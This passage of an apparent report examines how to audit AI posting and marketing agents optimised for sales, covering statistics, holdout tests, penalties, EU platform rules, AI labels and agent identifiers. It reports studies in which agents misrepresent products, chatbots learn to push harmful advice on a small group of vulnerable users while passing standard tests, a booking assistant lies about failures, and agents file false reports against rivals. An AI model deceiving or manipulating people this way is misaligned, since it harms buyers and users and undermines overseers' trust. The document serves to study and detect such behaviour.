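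Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction. If p is the share of posts flagged, s the share of false posts that the checker catches and f the share of honest posts that it wrongly flags, the estimated share of false posts is

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{p-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.0179-0.01}{0.80-0.01}=0.01.$$

The auditor must estimate s and f from human-labeled posts, and small errors in f matter a lot when false posts are rare. Even with 1,000 labeled honest posts, uncertainty about f alone would give the 1% estimate a margin of about 0.8 percentage points either way.

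For rare claims, it is better to have a person read every flagged post and discard the false alarms, then read a random sample of the unflagged posts to estimate how many false ones the checker missed. That estimate is still rough, because in the example a sample of 500 unflagged posts would contain only about one false post.

### Comparing versions on the same products

To find out whether optimisation changed the agent, the owner needs a frozen copy of its model, prompts and memory from before optimisation began. Both versions then write posts about the same products from the same product record, and the auditor checks the posts without knowing which version wrote each one.

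The number of posts needed from each version is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of misrepresentation. The constants give a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For the rates of 0.91% and 1.43% that El and Zou measured for Qwen before and after rejection fine-tuning, the formula gives about 6,700 posts per version. With the rounded rates of 0.9% and 1.4%, it gives about 7,100.

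| Misrepresentation, old and new version | Posts needed per version | Time at 30 posts a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.91% and 1.43% | 6,700 | More than 4 years |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | About 18 months |
| 1% and 5% | 280 | About 9 weeks |

Published posts alone will therefore reveal only large changes within a reasonable time. But the agent can write thousands of unpublished test posts, even for a shop with few products. If the shop only wants to know about its own 67 mugs, each version of the agent can write 100 posts about each mug, in separate sessions so that earlier drafts don't influence later ones. The test should include the agent's choice among drafts. If that choice depends on live sales, test posts can show only how the drafts changed.

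These numbers assume a perfect checker. With the imperfect one described above, comparing raw flags would take about 17,500 posts per version. If a person removes the false alarms, about 8,400 are enough.

The checker's error rate may also differ between the two versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of labeled examples to correct the results for different models, because a judge's accuracy can vary between them. If a new version writes more boldly and the checker wrongly flags 1.5% of its honest posts instead of 1%, the measured rate of misrepresentation will rise by half a percentage point even if the true rate hasn't changed. That is about as large as the difference between El and Zou's two rates, so people should label examples from both versions.

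### Weighting posts by reach

Suppose an agent publishes 100 posts. Ninety-nine are honest and are shown 1,000 times each, and one is false and is shown 500,000 times. Only 1% of the posts are false, but the false post accounts for 83% of all showings. The 1% figure gives every post the same weight, regardless of how many people may have seen it.

A reach-weighted rate corrects this:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,m_i}{\sum_i v_i},$$

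where v is the number of showings of post i, and m is 1 if the post contains misrepresentation and 0 otherwise. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, use a similar idea in a simulated marketplace, where the harm from an invented claim grows with the number of buyers the seller reaches.

One post can change the weighted rate a lot, so an auditor should report it next to the ordinary rate. Neither rate accounts for how serious a claim is. A false statement about kidney disease that was shown 2,000 times is worse than one about a mug's color that was shown 50,000 times, so the auditor has to judge seriousness separately.

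Auditors can also use reach to decide what to read in full. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends combining random samples with deliberately chosen runs, such as those that succeeded suspiciously quickly. For a posting agent, good choices would be the posts shown most often, posts the agent deleted, and posts whose orders jumped without a change in price.

### A holdout that follows buyers

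Checking posts can't show what happened to the people who bought something. The seller needs a holdout group that doesn't see the posts, but it is hard to hide a public post from a random half of an account's followers. Instead, the seller can randomly assign half of its products to the current agent and the rest to the frozen version. Blocks usually affect the whole account, so the two versions have to alternate in randomly chosen weeks to compare how many each one causes.

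The seller then compares refunds, complaints, blocks and sales, and asks buyers a few weeks later whether they would buy the product again. As in the Javo trial, the seller should decide beforehand how large an increase in refunds or complaints would stop the test.

A customer survey at checkout can miss differences between chatbots that appear once buyers know whether the product meets their requirements. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with the help of one of two chatbots. One had been trained on ratings given right after each conversation, and the other on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Participants first rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71.

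By the formula above, a shop needs about 680 answers per version to distinguish a 10% regret rate from a 15% one. If one buyer in five answers, that means 3,400 buyers per version, and more if regret varies a lot between products. A small shop may have too few buyers for this and have to settle for reading its complaints.

The share of buyers who regret their purchase can also mislead if the new version attracts different people. The rate of regretted orders per 10,000 showings avoids this problem because it includes orders from the additional customers the agent should not have persuaded.

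### What claim checks miss

A true statement can mislead, as "Hot for four hours" would if the test had used a sealed mug that nobody drank from. In *Machine Bullshit*, training the shopping assistant for satisfaction increased such statements by 57.8%, and they became more harmful. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, if the product didn't meet the buyer's requirement, to 1 for the cheapest one that did. A true but misleading statement was associated with a loss of 0.49 points before training and 0.89 after, while the loss for unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

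This kind of misleading text is hard to score. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify it and other forms of empty or evasive language, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. An auditor could avoid arguing over wording by showing a post to 100 people and asking what they now believe about the product, such as how long it would keep their coffee hot on a commute. If most of them give an answer that contradicts the product record, the post is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

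Pressure can also build up across posts. A single accurate "only three left" notice informs readers, but an agent that posts one every day about a different product is using scarcity as a sales technique. An auditor can check whether the share of posts that mention deadlines or low stock rises over time.

Harm to a small group is easy to miss. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. In a therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize those users and encouraged them in habits such as drug use, while giving the other users appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

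An agent can tailor its replies to each customer, while a public post has the same text for everyone. To test the replies, an auditor could pose as two customers, ask a private copy of the agent the same question, and compare the answers when only one customer mentions being desperate for pain relief. The auditor can also track the topics of ordinary posts. If an agent that sells "daily wellness" capsules writes about chronic pain more often each week, it may be drifting toward people who are easy to persuade.

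### Approval and limits on volume

Human approval is the most common safeguard, but the evidence for it is poor. People approved the Rosabella videos, and a researcher read every comment with an invented life story before it went to Reddit. Approval is more likely to work if the reviewer sees the results of the claim check and earns nothing from the sale. Even then, a reviewer who reads 30 posts a week will see a false one only about every three weeks if 1% are false, and may stop looking carefully. The owner could occasionally include posts with known false claims in the review to measure how many the reviewer catches.

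There is little direct evidence on limiting how many posts an agent publishes. Such limits let a person read every post, and they reduce how many people a bad post can reach before someone notices. But an agent that publishes one post a day can still choose it from a hundred tested drafts, so limiting the number of drafts tested may matter as much as limiting the number of posts.

### Changing what the agent is rewarded for

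The owner can also subtract a penalty from the metric whenever the checker flags a post. Suppose that a false claim brings in g extra orders and the penalty is k orders. With s and f as before, the false claim stops paying when

$$k\,(s-f)>g.$$

In the mug example, "hot all day" brought in 40 extra orders. With a checker that catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the penalty for a flagged post has to be about 51 orders to cancel that gain. If the agent finds a wording that the checker catches only 10% of the time, the penalty has to be about 444 orders. A penalty just large enough to deter obvious lies therefore still leaves subtle ones profitable.

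Williams and colleagues saw something like this when they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings began talking users out of booking instead. Using the flagged conversations as negative examples did not reliably solve the problem either.

Yang and colleagues tested a penalty based on customer complaints, without retraining the models. Simulated sellers, instructed to be honest, wrote product listings. Under competition, they made up 63% to 80% of the attributes they added, and none of six phrasings of the instruction worked reliably. In *Toolflation*, by contrast, one sentence about honesty helped a great deal. Yang and colleagues used older models and a different task, so an owner should test such a sentence before relying on it.

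The penalty lowered a seller's rating only when complaints exceeded the number expected from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty. But the lower rating barely changed what dishonest sellers wrote. They improved when, after their rating fell, they also received a short note telling them to reconsider their recent actions. When they kept a memory of that lesson, the rate of invented attributes fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The owner of a posting agent could try this by showing the agent complaints together with the posts that caused them. The method fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

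Delayed metrics have the most encouraging evidence. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, 64% of buyers who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings regretted their purchase, compared with 23% of those who used the one trained on simulated outcomes. The products were imaginary and nobody lost money, so real buyers may behave differently.

An owner can use this result in two ways. One is to count orders that still stand after five weeks instead of orders within seven days. This slows learning, though the agent could keep using the seven-day figures for decisions that can't mislead anyone, such as the time of day to post. The other is to test drafts on simulated customers who see the product record after they choose and then say whether they regret their choice. This takes minutes and would let them discover that a pitch was false, which the buyers in El and Zou's simulation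 couldn't do.

Neither works if nobody knows the outcome, which is common with supplements. The owner then has no later result to reward, and should keep the agent from making the claim until there is evidence for it.

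## Auditing from outside: platforms, researchers and other agents

Customers, competitors and journalists can read an agent's posts, count the likes, and buy and test the product, but they can't read the agent's logs or run a frozen copy of it. If a journalist fills a "hot all day" mug and finds the coffee lukewarm after five hours, that is enough to show the claim is false.

Showing why the agent made the claim is much harder. Suppose the journalist has saved every post for a year, and the share with false claims rose from 1% to 5%. The agent may have learned from its sales that exaggeration works. But the owner may also have written a bolder prompt or switched to a new model, or an employee may have taken over the account. Outsiders can't see the agent's goal or the commercial metric, so they can prove that a claim is false but not that optimisation caused it. The audit of Twitter's ranking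 compared it with a chronological feed, but nobody outside the company has a copy of the agent from before it began learning.

An outsider could like only the agent's posts that mention camping and check whether it writes more of them. If it does, that would show that the agent responds to likes, but not that it learned to lie. The experiment also comes close to the fake engagement that platforms prohibit.

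Regulators can often act on false claims without knowing what caused them, because general consumer laws don't require intent. The remedy still depends on the cause, since correcting one post will do little to prevent others if the metric rewards false claims.

### How often AI labels appear

Platforms promise to label images and videos made with AI. They rely largely on Content Credentials, data in a file that record which software made it. When someone uploads the file, the platform reads the data and can add a label.

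In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported a test of 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. Only 169 (33%) were correctly labeled. TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

A second test in March 2026 used more than 200 new images and videos. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

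Whether a platform labeled an AI-generated file depended largely on the tool that made it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, while Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to files from its own site, meta.ai. If labels reduce clicks, as some of the studies of disclosure found, an agent that has several image generators and tests its drafts on live audiences may come to prefer whichever generator's images go unlabeled, even if it has no information about labels.

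Both tests took place before the EU's transparency duties began in August 2026, so the rates may be higher now. YouTube has also started labeling AI videos automatically, whether or not the creator discloses AI use. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* notes that a label does not affect recommendations or the creator's ability to earn money.

Even perfect labels of this kind would not identify posting agents, because they describe how someone made an image or video, not who decided to publish it. An agent can write a false claim under a real photograph and get no label. A person can also pass X's test of whether a human runs a suspect profile, then hand the account to an agent. Instagram was testing a voluntary label for whole profiles in May 2026, according to StreamingMeme's *Instagram tests voluntary AI creator labels for profiles* (2026), but sellers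 who pose as customers are unlikely to use it.

Researchers can also look for AI content themselves. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) estimates that about 24% of the misinformation it identified on TikTok, and 19% on YouTube, was AI-generated. These figures don't show how much of the AI-generated misinformation an agent chose to post.

### Why advertising libraries miss many unpaid posts

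The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms used each month by at least 10% of the EU population, about 45 million people. These duties include keeping a public repository of advertisements (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). TikTok has committed to showing each ad there in full, as it appeared in users' feeds, along with the web address it linked to, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

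The Act treats a post as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. But the repository must also include unpaid posts that users have declared to be commercial, and platforms must give users a way to declare them. A brand's own posts and the supplement videos by TikTok affiliates therefore belong in the repository if whoever posted them declared them. Undeclared posts stay out unless someone pays to promote them, and a seller who poses as a customer can't declare a post without revealing the pretence.

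If the agent declares none of its posts and the owner later pays to promote the best-selling one, only that post enters the repository. An auditor wouldn't see the undeclared versions it outsold, and so couldn't tell from the repository whether the wording had become bolder. The only reliable way to get the full sequence is to save the account's posts as they appear, checking often enough to catch the ones the agent deletes.

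### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. Under paragraph 12, they apply to the platform itself for public data, such as posts and like counts. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, and a national regulator decides whether to approve the request. That regulator is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán (2025), which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered at the time.

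The European Commission has enforced the rule on public data against X. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for three breaches, which concerned its advertising repository, its misleading blue checkmark and researchers' access to data. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the decision as the first of its kind. X had delayed researchers' applications, set tight quotas and blocked scraping (collecting posts automatically from the website). According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, platforms may not use prices to restrict research, and their contracts may not ban eligible researchers from scraping.

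X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out its plan for the repository and data access. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements. X and Elon Musk are challenging the decision in court. The United States asked in September to intervene on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The EU says it will defend the fine.

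Access to non-public data has started slowly. Before the application portal opened on October 28, 2025, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator that they expected to file 602 requests in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 requests by May 19, 2026. In September none had been approved, according to notes from a conference talk in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

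One rejected data request concerned hidden influencer marketing on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report that they applied on the first day and failed five of the seven criteria. They worked full time at universities but couldn't prove that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had also said too little about data security, their independence from commercial interests, and why they needed the data. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure and needs a university's lawyers and security officers from the start.

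A study of posting agents would also have to concern a systemic risk to the EU. A study of fake doctors might qualify because the Act mentions public health, but a study of one shop's leaking mugs almost certainly would not. Competitors can't apply because researchers must be free of commercial interests. Each platform requires a separate application.

Approved access could still be valuable. TikTok Shop handles both the videos and the orders, so its data might show whether an account repeated the claims that had sold best. That would be much better evidence of optimisation than public posts. The data would not include the seller's prompts or unpublished drafts.

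### Linking an account to its owner

A checkmark on X does not establish who runs an account. Anyone can buy one without X meaningfully verifying their identity, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

Several proposals would give AI agents identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching one to an agent's outputs so that others can trace an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would identify each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that if an agent splits a job among several helpers, an identifier could link them all to the original agent.

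An identifier's usefulness depends on its type. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a record that includes a global identifier for the agent, a code computed from its model's weights, and an identifier for its owner. The owner identifier would expose the ten invented customers who praise a massage roller by showing that they share an owner. Their usernames look unrelated, and their shared model proves little because many companies use it.

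The seller of the roller has a strong incentive not to register those accounts. A service that deals only with agents can refuse any agent without an identifier, but a social network can't easily do this because an unregistered agent can pass for a person.

A different approach traces an agent only after it has caused harm. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, start from the fact that most capable agents run on a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which they call the vendor. People harmed by an agent can see what it does but not which account pays for it. The vendor can see the account but doesn't know what the agent did outside. The proposed method connects the two:

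1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. For a posting agent, this could be a made-up order number in a reply to one of its posts.
2. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the phrase enters the vendor's logs.
3. The authorised body gives the vendor the phrase and a narrow time window.
4. The vendor searches its logs and finds the account.

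An owner could try to avoid detection by rewriting all incoming text before the agent reads it, but the agent still needs the text's meaning to respond sensibly. Chocron and colleagues therefore also developed signals based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. In their tests, exact phrases worked almost perfectly when owners weren't hiding, and signals based on meaning still worked well when they were.

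The method could also help determine cause. The vendor's logs contain the text that went into the model, which for a posting agent probably includes its goal and recent sales figures. A court could order the vendor to hand over these logs even if the seller had deleted its own.

This method doesn't work for an agent that never reads replies, or for one whose owner runs the model on their own computers. The Iranian and Chinese influence campaigns used models that anyone can download. The method may also lead only to a marketing agency with many clients, and someone would then have to find out which client the posts were for.

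### Marketing agents under Meta's rules

Platforms could also let agents report each other, since competitors have a reason to read each other's posts. In July, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this for *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* in a simulated market with 16, 32 or 64 marketing agents. Each agent promoted one of the products from El and Zou's experiment and published a post in each of 15 rounds. A panel of 64 simulated users voted for their favorite posts, and the agents saw the most popular ones before writing again.

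The agents had to follow nine rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, including bans on deceptive claims, body shaming and implying knowledge of a viewer's health. Ye and Steinhardt made half of the agents prone to break rules, in some runs by fine-tuning them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, and in others by prompting them to win at all costs. When the platform simply removed every agent that another agent reported, these agents misused reports to get rid of competitors.

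Having a small language model check each report before removing anyone helped, but agents could keep filing false reports at no cost. The most consistent method also judged each agent by its record. It gave every agent a reliability score,

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+3\,(1+2+\dots+f)},$$

where v is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed and f the number it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. One rejected report cuts the score to 1/3, a second to 1/6 and a third to about 0.1. The platform adds up the scores of the agents that report a competitor, and runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while one with a poor record needs support from others.

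The penalty rises with each rejected report, which is meant to stop agents from hiding false reports among true ones. To return to its starting score of 2/3, an agent needs 6 confirmed reports after one rejection, 18 after two and 36 after three. An agent that files 300 reports can therefore include at most 9 false ones without falling below 2/3. The limit would be 42 if every rejection counted three times as much as a confirmation, and 100 if they counted equally.

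The table shows how well each method separated agents that broke the rules from agents that didn't. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means roughly that rule-breakers were twice as likely to be removed as compliant agents.

| How the platform handled reports | Fine-tuned agents | Agents told to win at all costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.97 |
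| Checked each report first | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Also removed agents whose reports failed the check | 1.95 | 1.73 |
| Weighed reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 3.26 |
| Weighed by record, with rising penalties | 2.76 | 3.25 |

Ye and Steinhardt report that their best method removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest while catching the same share of rule-breakers. The method with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of 12 settings, which included a simulated chatbot market and a fishery. Removing agents after one failed report did best when a prompt explicitly told agents to abuse the system, but it also punished honest mistakes.

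The benefit of using a record looks more reliable than that of rising penalties. When Ye and Steinhardt reran the last method with fine-tuned agents and four runs instead of eight, it scored 3.40 instead of 2.76, a larger difference than the gap between the last two rows.

The checker had access to the rules, an agent's recent posts and the reason for the report, but not the agent's reasoning or a product record. These limits are realistic for a platform. The checker could catch a post advertising a miracle cure but could not determine whether a mug stays hot for four hours or eight.

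### What enforcement costs honest sellers

Half of the simulated agents were chosen to misbehave, which is probably far more than on a real platform. If rule-breakers are 2.76 times as likely to be removed and make up half of all agents, about 27% of removed agents are innocent. If they make up only 5% of agents and the ratio stays the same, 87% of those removed are innocent. The ratio might well improve, because there would be fewer bad agents to file false reports. A platform should test such a system on a realistic mix of sellers before using it to remove agents automatically.

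A wrongful removal is worst for a small shop with one account and no contact at the platform. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future work consider milder penalties, such as showing an agent's posts to fewer people or suspending it for a time. Mistakes would then do less harm, but the penalties would also deter less.

Rising penalties eventually hurt careful agents too. Under the formula, an honest agent whose reports are wrong 1% of the time falls below its starting score after about 3,200 reports, and one that is wrong 5% of the time does so after just over 100. The simulation was too short to show this. A platform that used the method for years would have to let old mistakes expire.

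Labels can hurt honest sellers too. Influencer Marketing Hub reports that some brands found an "AI Info" label on real product photos because the files still carried data from earlier edits in Adobe software. A large company can pay someone to fix this, but a small seller may notice only that fewer people click.

### Anonymous speech

Many people have good reasons to post anonymously, such as employees who criticise a company or patients who write about an illness. Some may use an AI agent to write or publish their posts. If every account that uses an agent had to display its owner's name, they would have to give up either the agent or their anonymity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

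A seller has a weaker claim to anonymity than a critic, because buyers need to know whom to hold responsible. A platform could therefore require only accounts that sell or advertise something to name their owners publicly. This would protect most anonymous speakers, but an account that poses as an ordinary customer could also hide its owner until someone showed that it was advertising.

Chocron and colleagues' method avoids constant disclosure, since nobody looks up an account's owner until an authorised body asks. But a government could use it to identify critics as easily as it could identify fraudsters, by planting a phrase in a reply to a critic's posts. The vendor is supposed to refuse requests without a legitimate basis and record every request. It must also keep each request secret from the account's owner, so the critic could not object before the vendor handed over their name.
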